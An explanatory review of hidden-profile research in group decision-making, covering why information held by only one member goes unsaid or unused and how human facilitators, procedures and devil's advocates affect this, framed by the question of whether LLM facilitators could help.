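# Can AI facilitators help groups surface information that only one member holds?

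## The hidden-profile task and what it shows

Hiring committees, juries and medical teams rest on the assumption that people can pool what they know and choose better together than any of them would alone. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s and have mostly found that groups pool information badly. Members talk mainly about facts that everyone already has, and a fact that only one person knows often has no effect on the decision. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, could help by joining the discussion.

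A committee of three is choosing between two candidates for a post. All three members have read the same references, which make the second candidate look stronger. One member also worked with the first candidate some years ago and knows that she rescued a failing project of exactly the kind the new post involves. The other two would choose the first candidate if they knew this. But the member may never bring it up, or may mention it only once, late in the meeting, before the discussion moves on. The question is whether an AI system could get the member to share this fact and then get the committee to use it.

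The stakes can be much higher than one appointment. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated them found that different US agencies had each held clues to the plot, and it blamed "human or systemic resistance to sharing information" for the failure to put the clues together.

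### The basic terms

Shared information means facts that all members (in some tasks, several members) know before the discussion starts. Private information, which older papers call "unshared", means facts that only one member knows. Groups tend to mention, repeat and rely on shared facts more than private ones, a tendency called the shared-information bias.

A hidden profile is a decision task in which the group can recognise the best option only by combining facts that different members hold alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. All three judges know A's bad points and B's good points. Each judge also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad points that the others don't.

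| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 6 bad |
| What each judge sees | 2 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 2 bad |

Every judge arrives preferring B, so a quick vote would unanimously choose the weaker candidate. Going over the shared facts again only strengthens the case for B. But if one judge reads out everything on her list, the other two now see four good points and three bad for A, and three good and four bad for B, so for them A comes out ahead. In the usual comparison condition, called a manifest profile, every member gets every fact and can see from the start that A is stronger.

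In the opening example, one member holds a single fact that settles the matter, whereas in most hidden-profile experiments the decisive information is spread across the whole group and no one fact is enough.

A facilitator is a person or AI system that helps a group discuss and decide but has no vote. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) divides what facilitators do into two kinds of intervention. A process intervention shapes how the group talks, for example by keeping time, calling on someone who has said little, or summarising. A content intervention adds something of the facilitator's own, such as a fact, an argument or a recommendation. In the hiring committee, asking the third member whether she has anything to add about the first candidate would be a process intervention. Telling the committee about the rescued project, or recommending the first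 candidate, would be a content intervention.

### The student-president experiment

The task goes back to Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), in which groups of four psychology students at Miami University acted as political caucuses. Each group had to pick the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Stasser and Titus wrote 16 facts about each candidate, such as grades, hobbies, and views on dormitory visiting hours and local drinking rules. They built the candidates using a separate sample's ratings of how desirable and important possible facts were. Candidate A counted as the best because it had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative.

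In 18 of the groups, every member read all the facts. In the rest, each member read ten of the 16 facts about each candidate. All four members read eight of the same facts, and each also read two that no one else saw, so the group together still had all 16.

Stasser and Titus gave every group member all four negative facts about A but divided his eight positive facts among them, two each. In one version, they did the opposite for B, giving everyone all four positive facts about him and each member just one of the four negative ones, so each member's facts favored B over A. In a second version, two members got descriptions that made B look best and two got descriptions that made C look best. The researchers expected this disagreement to make the groups talk more thoroughly and so bring out A's merits.

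The experimenters told participants in all conditions in advance that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others in the group might have facts they lacked. Each person studied the descriptions, privately noted a preference, handed them back and wrote down everything they could remember. The groups then discussed the options and chose one. Afterwards, members gave their private preferences again and repeated the memory test.

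| Who knew what | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Facts divided, members tilted towards B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Facts divided, members split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Across the two divided versions, seven of 38 groups (18%) chose A, fewer than the third expected if they had chosen among the three options at random. Individual members were also slightly less in favor of A after discussion than before, although every group had the information to correct the mistake.

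The choices followed the starting preferences closely. Across all groups, whether they had full or divided facts, a candidate who began with majority or unanimous support won in 30 of 31 cases. Where two members favoured one candidate and the other two each favoured someone different, the candidate with two supporters won 13 times out of 16. All seven groups that chose A with divided facts had at least two members who preferred A beforehand. Groups set up to disagree over B and C chose A slightly less often than the others, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

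The evidence about the conversations is indirect because it comes from the two memory tests. After discussion, members of the divided groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, and most members had already read those points. They did not remember more of the private facts. Stasser and Titus's explanation for this behavior is only one of several.

Differences in the students' tastes cannot be the main reason the groups failed to choose A. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes point out that as many as a third of the fully informed participants preferred someone else, which weakens the case for calling A the best. They reran a classic hidden-profile experiment with a rating attached to each characteristic and a cash reward for choosing the best option. Individual preferences became much more uniform, but the groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would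 have by guessing.

### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 such studies from 25 years of research in a meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with a manifest one.

The eightfold figure probably refers to the odds of success rather than the success rate, since meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes usually work with odds. The two measures can differ widely. In Stasser and Titus's data, the success rate fell from 83% to 18%, a factor of about four and a half, while the odds fell by a factor of about 22. If the eightfold figure does refer to odds, about a third of groups with divided facts would solve a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve. That is still a very large loss, but a smaller one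 than a fall to an eighth of the former rate, which would be 10%.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod's meta-analysis also found that, across the 65 studies, groups discussed substantially more shared than private information, as Han (2026) summarises in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two further results from the same meta-analysis that matter more for designing a facilitator. The extent to which members pooled their private facts had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of the decision, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The extent to which the discussion concentrated on private facts had a correlation of only 0.25. How many of the private facts come out seems to matter more than how much of the conversation they take up. These are correlations, though, and groups that pool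 well may be better in other ways too. Even if pooling does improve decisions, a correlation of 0.56 is low enough that many groups could hear the facts and still choose badly.

Adding people does not appear to solve the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony* reports that earlier studies associated larger groups with longer discussions and a greater proportion of shared facts, but not necessarily with more private facts or better outcomes. Tausczik and Boons (2018), in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, used much larger groups than usual, asking crowds of 30 online workers to choose among four job candidates on the basis of 18 skill tests. About 62% of the statements in the discussions were about which candidate to pick, while only 23% mentioned the facts at all and 3% gave a specific one. The crowds clearly did not pool what they knew, though the study was small, with 13 crowds, and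 the workers could come and go as they liked.

Groups also struggle with this task in the settings where researchers now test AI. Córdova and colleagues asked online groups of three to choose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each participant saw six attributes per candidate, four public and two private, and each participant's information favored a different candidate. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right one, about the rate expected if each group had picked a candidate at random.

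### What the task leaves out

Tausczik and Boons chose an invented problem so they could be certain who knew which facts and which facts were shared. Nobody can know that about a crowd outside an experiment. When a real committee makes a poor appointment, for example, an observer can rarely tell whether a crucial fact went unsaid or whether nobody had it.

The hidden-profile task differs from a real meeting most in having a right answer. Nicholson and colleagues describe these tasks as always having an "optimal" answer, which is true because the experimenter puts it there. Alsobay and colleagues, for instance, score each positive fact as plus one, each negative fact as minus one and each neutral fact as zero, and call the option with the highest total the best. Córdova and colleagues count "exceptional" ratings. A real committee has no such scale. One member may think a single serious weakness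 outweighs five strengths, and pooling more facts will not show that she is mistaken. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean the option that most of the group's available information supported, and said explicitly that they did not mean "correct". An experimenter can therefore count how often a facilitator helped groups find the answer, but in most real meetings anyone could establish at most whether the relevant facts were raised and considered.

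*Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups are less likely to overlook private facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. If so, groups in ordinary meetings, where members expect to make a judgement, could be worse at pooling information than groups that think they are solving a puzzle.

Hidden-profile experiments measure how groups cope when first impressions mislead, but they don't show how often that happens in real meetings. Stasser and Titus work through a case with three members, seven facts in favour of option A and four in favour of option B. If everyone knows everything, everyone prefers A. If the private facts are spread evenly, each member sees three facts for A and two for B, and still prefers A. Even when all four of B's facts are shared and three of A's are private, each member sees five facts for A and four for B.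 Members arrive preferring B only when six of A's seven facts are private and all of B's are shared, so that each member sees three facts for A and four for B. In the other arrangements, the group could vote without discussion and still choose the better option, so a facilitator would have much less to offer.

Information in real groups is also less clear than in these experiments, where participants receive short written statements they have no particular reason to doubt. The committee member's story about the rescued project is one person's recollection of events some years ago, and her colleagues might reasonably give it less weight than a reference they can all read. Other facts are only partly known, or two people know different versions of them.

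Finally, the experiments mostly put strangers together and give them the same goal. Córdova and colleagues paid a bonus if all three members voted for the best candidate, so nobody gained by holding anything back. Colleagues who have worked together for years have an advantage because they know whom to ask. Han notes that coordination improves when members know who has which expertise. But long-time colleagues also have reasons to stay silent that Stasser and Titus's students did not. The member who worked with the first candidate may have learned about the project in confidence, or may not want to contradict the head of department, who has already said he prefers the second.

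## Why a fact known to one person goes unsaid or unused

The committee member who saw the first candidate rescue a failing project might never mention it, or she might mention it and her colleagues might still vote for the second candidate. These failures have different causes, and a facilitator who prevents one may do nothing about the other.

Groups seem both to leave such facts unsaid and to fail to use them. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. All three members knew half the facts, and each remaining fact was known to only one member. The amount of this private information that groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions, while the amount of shared information they discussed did not. The preferences that members brought to the discussion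 also affected the decision.

### Why shared facts come up more often

One explanation is mostly statistical. Stasser and Titus proposed that a discussion works like a sample drawn from what the members know. A fact that four members know has four chances of being mentioned, while a fact that only one knows has one chance.

Suppose that each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that one person leaves it out is 1 − p. If n people know it, the chance that they all leave it out is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it comes up is

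1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a private fact n is 1, and the formula reduces to p. For a group of four it gives these values:

| Chance that a member mentions a given fact (p) | Shared fact comes up | Private fact comes up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If members talk more, p, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, rises. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 narrows the gap between shared and private facts, but two in five private facts still go unsaid. The gap closes completely only if everyone says everything they know. In a group that starts out very quiet, more talk widens the gap at first because the chance of being mentioned rises faster for shared facts than for private ones.

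In the student-president task, the best candidate had eight good points, all private in the divided versions, and four bad points that everyone knew. With p at 0.3, a group would on average hear three of the four bad points and two or three of the eight good ones. The best candidate can therefore look poor even if no one in the group is biased or has any preference among the candidates.

The formula doesn't account for the order in which facts come up. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) describes how Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys added this in 1994. As a discussion goes on, the group uses up its shared facts, and the next new fact is more likely to be a private one. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, for example, each student with divided facts started with eight shared facts and two private ones about the best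 candidate. A student choosing among them at random would pick a private fact one time in five. Once the group had mentioned six of the shared facts, a student who hadn't yet mentioned either private fact would pick one half the time. Private facts therefore tend to come up late, and a group that votes early will miss many of them.

Giving every fact the same p is unrealistic, though, because people are more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest that members may want to look consistent, may feel that their part is to explain their own preference, or may find the supporting facts more convincing. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that participants preferred to discuss and ask for facts that fitted their preference.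 In a hidden profile, the private facts that matter most usually count against their owner's first choice, so they probably have a lower p than other facts. The formula may therefore understate the problem.

The formula also covers only the first mention of a fact. Even after both shared and private facts have come up, groups repeat the shared ones more often. The number of people who could have raised a fact first does not explain that.

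### Why a group can hear a fact and ignore it

Part of the explanation is that people trust a fact more when someone else can confirm it, an effect called social validation. If one committee member says that the second candidate has excellent references, the others can confirm it because they have read them. When another member describes the rescued project, nobody else can vouch for it. Brodbeck and colleagues cite an experiment by Mojzisch and others in which participants rated corroborated facts more favourably, whether they already knew those facts or first heard them from another member. People also rate information they already hold as more valid than information that others bring, which puts a fact known to only one member at a disadvantage with the rest of the group.

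Lightle and colleagues note that a group's reluctance to rely on a claim nobody else can check may be entirely reasonable. This reluctance does harm in most hidden-profile experiments because the experimenter has made every private fact true.

Members also judge new facts in light of the preference they have already formed, which psychologists call preference-consistent evaluation. This can happen without stubbornness or wishful thinking. A fact that conflicts with someone's view suggests that something is wrong, so they examine it closely and tend to find weaknesses. They check facts that fit their view less closely. As a result, the conflicting facts seem weaker on average, even if they are just as strong.

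In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (2003), Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested whether people's tendency to favor information that fits their preference could keep them from solving a hidden profile even without a group. Each participant read partial information about job candidates and then, alone, read the transcript of an invented discussion that included every fact and in which nobody pushed for a decision. Most of the people whose initial information had been misleading still failed to pick the best candidate.

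Whenever a speaker in the transcript mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed it, so participants could instead have been responding to social validation. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated the two explanations in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*. They gave some participants information favouring candidate C, then a transcript in which the confirmed facts favoured B and the full set favoured A. If confirmation had been the main influence, these participants should have switched to B, but 58% stayed with C, 19% chose B and 23% chose A.

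Their second experiment replaced the transcript with lists of facts about three candidates for a professorship. Some participants read one list, named their preferred candidate and then received the other two lists. Others received all three lists at once and made a single choice. A third set read one complete list with no repetition. The researchers also ran ordinary groups of three, in which each member had read one of the lists.

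| What participants did | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Read one list, named a preference, then read the other two | 25% of 16 people |
| Read all three lists before choosing | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one complete list before choosing | 87% of 15 people |
| Read one list each, named a preference, then met as a group | 7% of 15 groups |

People in the top two rows had the same facts by the end and could study them for as long as they liked. The main difference was that the first group had already formed a preference from a third of the material. The samples are small, and the first group's opening list was labelled "your information", which may have made those participants more attached to it. But the gap is too large to put down to chance, and forgetting is unlikely to explain it.

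Faulmüller and colleagues then estimated how groups would do if this were their only problem. If every fact comes out but each of three members still has only a 25% chance of recognising the best candidate, 16% of groups will choose correctly by majority vote. If one member who sees the answer can always persuade the others, 58% will, since that is the chance that at least one of the three sees it (1 − 0.75³). Even a facilitator who got every private fact into the open could expect many groups to fail, unless the facilitation also changed how members judged those facts.

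Some groups hardly discuss the facts. They find out who prefers what and settle on the option with the most support, which Brodbeck and colleagues call a negotiation focus. They cite a study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which about a third of juries voted early and frequently, another third reviewed the evidence before considering a verdict, and the rest had no clear style. Gigone and Hastie gave groups an average of 36 similar decisions to make in 56 minutes, and found that members mostly combined their opinions and paid little attention to anything else. That is not surprising when groups have about a minute and a half per decision, but many real committees work at a similar pace.

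Negotiating is quick, and it does no harm when most members already prefer the best option. In a hidden profile, it is very unlikely to lead the group to the best option, because there may be no one arguing for it.

### How the causes reinforce one another

Brodbeck and colleagues combined these findings in the information asymmetries model. By an asymmetry they mean an imbalance, either in who knows what or in how the group treats what it knows. The model covers three imbalances of treatment:

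- **Negotiation focus:** members trade preferences when they could be pooling facts.
- **Discussion bias:** they mention and repeat shared facts, and facts that support their preferences, more than other facts.
- **Evaluation bias:** they give those same kinds of fact more credit when they hear them.

The model predicts that a group will outperform a lone decision-maker or a simple vote if each member's own information points to the wrong option but the group treats all the facts evenly. If each member's information already points to the right option, a biased discussion still prevents members from learning from one another but is unlikely to lead the group to the wrong choice.

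The model's main contribution is to explain how the biases reinforce one another. A group that negotiates tends to stop early, when shared facts still dominate the discussion. Members who consider a fact weak are less likely to mention it, so biased evaluation also keeps facts out of the discussion. In the hiring committee, the third member may decide that one project years ago hardly matters against the other candidate's glowing references, and so leave it out. This would look to her colleagues like a failure to share, although it began with her judgement of the fact.

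In 2007, Brodbeck and colleagues listed another link as untested, the one between negotiating over preferences and judging facts in light of those preferences. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt later found some support for it in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*. Members who held the majority view were more biased towards their own preference when they judged private facts. An early show of hands may therefore do harm even if the group keeps talking, because most members learn that others share their view. Researchers still use the model, and Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) extended it to teams that include an AI system in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*

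### Members who would rather not share

All of these explanations assume that members want the group to choose well. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero questioned this in 2004, arguing that people in real groups also have private goals and may share or hold back facts to serve those goals. A manager who controls useful information has some power over colleagues who need it, and may look better if a rival's proposal fails.

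*Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) tested the effect of such motives on 30 groups of three French psychology students. Each group had to work out who was responsible for a road accident from 28 clues, 19 of them shared. Each member also had three private clues, and the material led each of them to suspect a different innocent person. Members kept their papers during the discussion and knew which clues were private, so anyone who held one back was unlikely to have forgotten it or missed that it was private.

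Toma and Butera told half the groups to find the best answer together. In the other half, they told each member to outdo the others by being the first to offer the best solution. There was no prize for winning. They counted the clues each group mentioned and how often members ruled out a suspect whom one member had favoured. They then repeated the experiment with 28 groups of students from various subjects.

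| | Cooperating groups | Competing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Private clues as a share of all clues mentioned | 65% and 62% | 38% and 34% |
| Times members ruled out someone's first suspect | 4.2 and 4.6 | 1.6 and 1.4 |
| Groups in which every member got the right answer | 93% and 85% | 33% and 22% |
| Groups in which at least one member did | 93% and 85% | 60% and 50% |

*Each cell gives the first experiment and then the second.*

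The competing groups mentioned about as many shared clues as the cooperating groups did, but mainly kept back the private ones. In the second experiment, members of competing groups reported more mistrust of one another, and differences in mistrust statistically accounted for both the withholding and the reluctance to rule out suspects. However, members were asked about mistrust after the discussion, so a frustrating conversation could have produced some of it.

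The comparison probably exaggerates how much motives affect the final answer. Competing members had no reason to help one another reach the right conclusion, so the fairest measure is whether anyone in the group reached it, and the gap between competing and cooperating groups is smaller on that measure. Competing members were also racing one another. In the first experiment, their discussions lasted a little over two minutes on average, while cooperating groups talked for more than three and a half. Cooperating groups may have shared more private clues partly because they talked longer.

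Toma and Butera also found that ruling out suspects predicted a correct answer better than sharing private clues did when both were in the same statistical model. This agrees with the work on biased evaluation, although the two measures overlap. For example, a member who says that Mrs Y is innocent because the guilty person is a man has both shared a clue and ruled out a suspect.

Competition also makes people less willing to change their minds when others disagree with them. In *Strategic use of preference confirmation in group decision making*, Toma, Gilles and Butera had students work alone on the same case and imagine two colleagues who supplied further clues. When the students knew that the colleagues favoured other suspects, 14 of 20 kept their first choice if the colleagues were rivals for a promotion, compared with 4 of 20 if all three would be promoted together. In a second study,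 where the colleagues agreed with the student's first choice, cooperating students held on to it more than competing students did, so cooperation does not always make people more willing to change their minds.

### Groups that wanted the right answer and still failed

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, tested whether removing selfish motives and differences of taste would get groups to share and use what each member knew. Students in groups of four elected a candidate whose characteristics had all been rated for them. Every member earned $1 for each of the winner's positive ratings and lost 50 cents for each negative one, so nobody could gain by hiding a fact or reasonably argue that a good point was unimportant.

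In the first experiment, students had three minutes to study ten ratings for each of three candidates, then handed in their sheets before the discussion. Groups picked the best candidate in 2 of 18 elections. In later rounds, students kept their sheets during the discussion, and groups picked the best candidate in all 12 elections.

The sampling formula explains much of the difference if p is the chance that a member remembers a rating. Students remembered only 33% of what they had read. At that rate, a shared rating has an 80% chance of reaching the discussion, compared with 33% for a private one. In the version where members arrived preferring B, the best candidate was worth $6 and B only $2. But on the ratings a group could expect to recall, the best candidate would appear worth about $1.05 and B about $2.54. Lightle and colleagues calculated that members would have had to remember more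 than 58% of what they had read for the best candidate to appear worth more than B.

The second experiment used a shorter task, with seven characteristics per candidate, of which each student saw four. Memory improved greatly, and the 32 students recalled 85% of the ratings correctly. A model in which groups pooled everything they correctly remembered predicted that they would find the best candidate 78% of the time, but they did so in 14 of 40 elections (35%).

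The groups did not appear to be holding back or ignoring facts. They completely filled in 60% of their checklists for recording what members said, and in 93% of cases they chose the candidate with the highest total on their own checklist, or one tied for highest. But the checklists contained mistakes because students had misremembered 13% of the ratings, for instance writing "positive" for a negative characteristic.

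Discussion corrected these mistakes mainly when they involved shared ratings. If one member misremembered a shared rating, three others had seen it and could object, and the groups corrected 124 of 141 such errors (88%). If someone misremembered a private rating, nobody else could tell. In a hidden profile, the shared facts favour the wrong option and the private facts favour the right one, so the group corrects errors in the case for the wrong option but not in the case for the right one. Lightle and colleagues call this the group correction factor.

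One misreported rating could make a group choose the wrong candidate. Each positive rating now added $2 to a candidate's total, and each negative one subtracted $1. Suppose a checklist gives A $3 and B $5, but a member has reported one of A's private ratings as negative when it was positive. Correcting it would raise A's total to $6 and make A the better choice. Groups chose wrongly in 26 elections, and in 21 of those, correcting private errors might have revealed the best candidate. The researchers estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected private errors as reliably as shared ones.

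Some of the time groups spend on shared facts is therefore useful, because it clears up disagreements about what the facts are. The other explanations are still needed, though. The students misremembered more often in favour of the candidate they already preferred, so preference affected their memories too. Bare ratings are also probably easier to mix up than a story about a rescued project, although Lightle and colleagues argue that earlier experiments may have involved even more error.

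Their success rate of 12 out of 12 with the sheets on the table also depends on the fixed prices. Faulmüller and colleagues' participants had all the facts in writing too, but they had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, and three-quarters of those who had already formed a preference chose wrongly. Good notes may be enough when everyone agrees how to score the options. But a hiring committee has to weigh a rescued project against a set of references, and a first impression can still decide the outcome.

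### What each cause requires of a facilitator

If a fact goes unsaid because only one person knows it, encouraging everyone to talk more is inefficient, since it also makes shared facts more likely to come up. The facilitator would need to ask each member for information the others are unlikely to have, such as whether they have worked with either candidate, and keep the group from voting until everyone has answered.

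To guard against faulty memory, members would need to bring their notes to the meeting or write down what they know beforehand, while the source is in front of them. Lightle and colleagues also suggest having at least two people look at each candidate's record, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. This would also help with social validation. When only one person knows something, the facilitator could ask how she knows it and whether a document or a former colleague could confirm it, so that the committee has some basis for trusting it or setting it aside.

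To prevent negotiation, a facilitator would have to keep members from sharing their preferences until the facts are out. Biased evaluation is harder to deal with because it can begin when a member reads the first file, before any facilitator is present. Besides getting more facts into the conversation, the facilitator would have to reach members before they settle on a favourite or persuade them to compare the candidates afresh with every fact in view.

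Deliberate silence is a different problem, because a member who has a reason to withhold something can decline to answer. A facilitator would have to reduce what she gains by keeping quiet or what she risks by speaking. Sometimes it would be wrong to try. If she learned about the rescued project in confidence, pressing her to speak would mean asking her to break a promise.

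## What human facilitators and meeting procedures achieve

Groups told to collect all the information before anyone stated a preference leaned towards shared facts just as much as other groups, and sometimes more. The instruction was meant to keep groups from settling on a favourite before they had heard the facts. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna tested a structured discussion of this kind in 1989, and other researchers tried versions of it in the 1990s. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) reviewed these experiments in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*.

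The sampling formula makes this less surprising, because getting a quiet group to say more can bring out more private facts and still widen the gap between the shared and private facts mentioned. Researchers who looked only at the gap would call that a failure, even though the group has more information to use.

### Bringing out more facts

Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, trained some groups of three in group decision-making, then asked every group who should teach an introductory psychology course. The trained groups discussed more of both their shared and their private facts. Untrained groups discussed shared facts first and private ones later, while trained groups discussed much the same mix throughout. A trained group that stopped early would therefore probably have missed fewer private facts than an untrained one.

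Putting more pressure on members seems to help less. In the same experiment, making the task more important made facts come out more slowly. Greitemeyer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which holding members accountable for their decision did not reduce the bias towards shared facts.

Another approach is to tell the group who is likely to know what. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, 1995) examined whether groups pool more private knowledge when each member has an assigned area of expertise. If the hiring committee knows that its third member is the expert on the first candidate, the others know whom to ask, and she knows that they expect her to contribute. They may also trust what she says about that candidate more, even if they can't confirm it.

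The group needs to know where the private facts are, not only that they exist. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that in the 1995 experiment, merely warning members that their information differed did not affect the bias. In an experiment published in 1996, Schittekatte made members aware of where to look for private facts, and the bias shrank. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, add that groups whose members all know who is expert in what discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it more appropriately and generally perform better.

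In a real meeting, hardly anyone knows beforehand which facts only one person has. A chair can sometimes make a good guess, for example when a committee member and a candidate once worked for the same employer. A chair who guesses wrong could direct questions to people with nothing to add.

Private facts are also easy to lose after someone has mentioned them. *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* cites Stewart and Stasser's 1995 finding that groups' written summaries are more likely to include facts that were widely known before the discussion than facts that only one member knew. A committee that relies on its minutes to correct a one-sided discussion may therefore find that the minutes are slanted the same way.

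Leaders can help keep private facts in a discussion by repeating them. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases. They gave all three physicians some of the facts about each case and divided the rest among them. The physicians brought up shared facts earlier and more often, as students do. But team leaders repeated substantially more of the case information than their colleagues did, and they repeated private facts at a steadily increasing rate as the discussion went on. The researchers took this as evidence that leaders manage the team's information. Such repetition could help a team remember a symptom that only one member knew about, but this doesn't show that the team will diagnose the patient correctly.

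A leader's style affects both how many private facts a group mentions and how often the leader repeats them. *Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) compared participative leaders, who involve the others in the decision, with directive leaders, who take more control of it. Groups with a participative leader discussed more facts, both shared and private. Directive leaders repeated more facts, especially private ones. Neither style always led to better decisions, because the result also depended on what the leader knew beforehand. A participative style helped when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, probably because it gave the others more chance to object.

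These leaders had information of their own, so their views could interfere. A facilitator with no information about the candidates and no vote could in principle draw facts out of everyone and then repeat the ones that only one member knew.

### When more facts do not lead to a better choice

Dennis (1996), in *Information Exchange and Use in Group Decision Making*, compared spoken discussion with discussion through a group support system, software for exchanging comments and ideas during a meeting. Each participant had different facts, and the group had to combine them to find the best option. The groups that talked exchanged only a small part of what they knew and made poor decisions. The groups that used the software exchanged about 50% more information, enough for every group to identify the best option, but only one group chose it.

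Dennis offers several possible reasons. Members may have been unable to fit the new facts into what they already knew, or the way they used the software may have hindered them. Facts on a screen may have been less noticeable than facts spoken aloud. Anonymous comments and late replies may also have made new facts less believable. Anonymity might encourage a nervous committee member to mention the rescued project, but it would hide that she had worked with the candidate, which is the main reason to believe her.

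The software would have looked like a success if Dennis had counted only the facts exchanged, so anyone testing a later tool has to measure the group's choice as well as its conversation. It also helps to ask members after the meeting what they learned from one another because, as Klocke (2007) points out in *Decision Making in Small Groups*, people have to perceive and understand a fact before it can enter into their decision. If they learned little, the tool needs to present the facts better, but if they remember the facts and still choose the wrong option, better presentation may not be enough.

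The same software can make decisions worse. *Information Exchange and Use in GSS and Verbal Group Decision Making* (Dennis, Hilmer and Taylor, 1997) found that it increased the exchange of information whether or not the group began with a clear majority. When a majority faced a minority, the software let the minority overcome the pull of the majority view, so groups using it made better decisions than groups that talked, and took no longer. When there was no majority preference, groups using the software took longer and made worse decisions. The researchers attributed this mainly to members' failure to process and use the information others shared.

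Groups still need to get the facts out. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that group discussion did harm because members pooled too little information overall, rather than because they favoured shared facts. But they also found that groups sometimes failed to solve hidden profiles even when nothing went wrong in the discussion. They argue that a successful tool also has to deal with the limits of individual judgement.

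Written lists may improve individual judgement. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports that people working on hidden profiles were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option if they listed and structured all the information about the options. This goes further than taking notes because it makes people set out the case for every option, including those they had dismissed. However, the experiment measured individual decisions, and a group could draw up a good list and still vote as it already intended.

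### Assigning someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the option the group favours. Earlier research found that devil's advocates and similar techniques generally improve group decisions. But Greitemeyer and colleagues noted that every member had the same information in the tasks typically used in this research, so the techniques may only have helped people make better use of what they already knew. That would not help a group whose members each know something different.

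They tested this with 28 groups of three students in Munich. Each group made four decisions, such as which flat to rent or whom to appoint to a professorship. In half the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, whatever their own view. The members then swapped roles until everyone had argued for all three options, and then had four minutes to discuss freely and decide. The swapping mattered because a member who only ever argued for one option would have no reason to mention a fact against it that only they knew.

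Across the four tasks, groups with advocates mentioned 44% of their private facts, compared with 38% in groups that discussed freely. They also mentioned more shared facts. The groups with advocates improved with practice, from 37% of private facts in the first task to 49% in the fourth, while the other groups did not. This may be because people need time to get used to arguing for something they don't believe.

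Advocates did not significantly improve the groups' decisions. In the three hidden-profile tasks, groups in the two conditions combined chose the best option only 7% of the time. They chose it 89% of the time in the fourth task, a manifest profile, in which each member's own information already favoured the best option even though some facts were private. With 14 groups in each condition, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but most groups with advocates still failed the hidden-profile tasks.

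The members' initial preferences explain most of the choices. In 64 of the 84 hidden-profile discussions, all three members arrived preferring the same wrong option. In 74 of the 81 discussions that began with at least two members in agreement, the group chose the option those members preferred. Videotapes showed that the advocates had followed their instructions and had not just told each other which option they preferred, so members seem to have heard the new facts and kept their original opinions.

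This version of the task was especially hard. Each member saw six good points and two bad ones for the most tempting option, and three good and three bad for the best one. In the teaching-award experiment described in *Information pooling*, each member's information supported the two professors equally, and discussing more private facts did tend to accompany better decisions. Extra facts may therefore help most when members haven't formed a strong preference.

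In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit might be smaller when hidden profiles are stronger.

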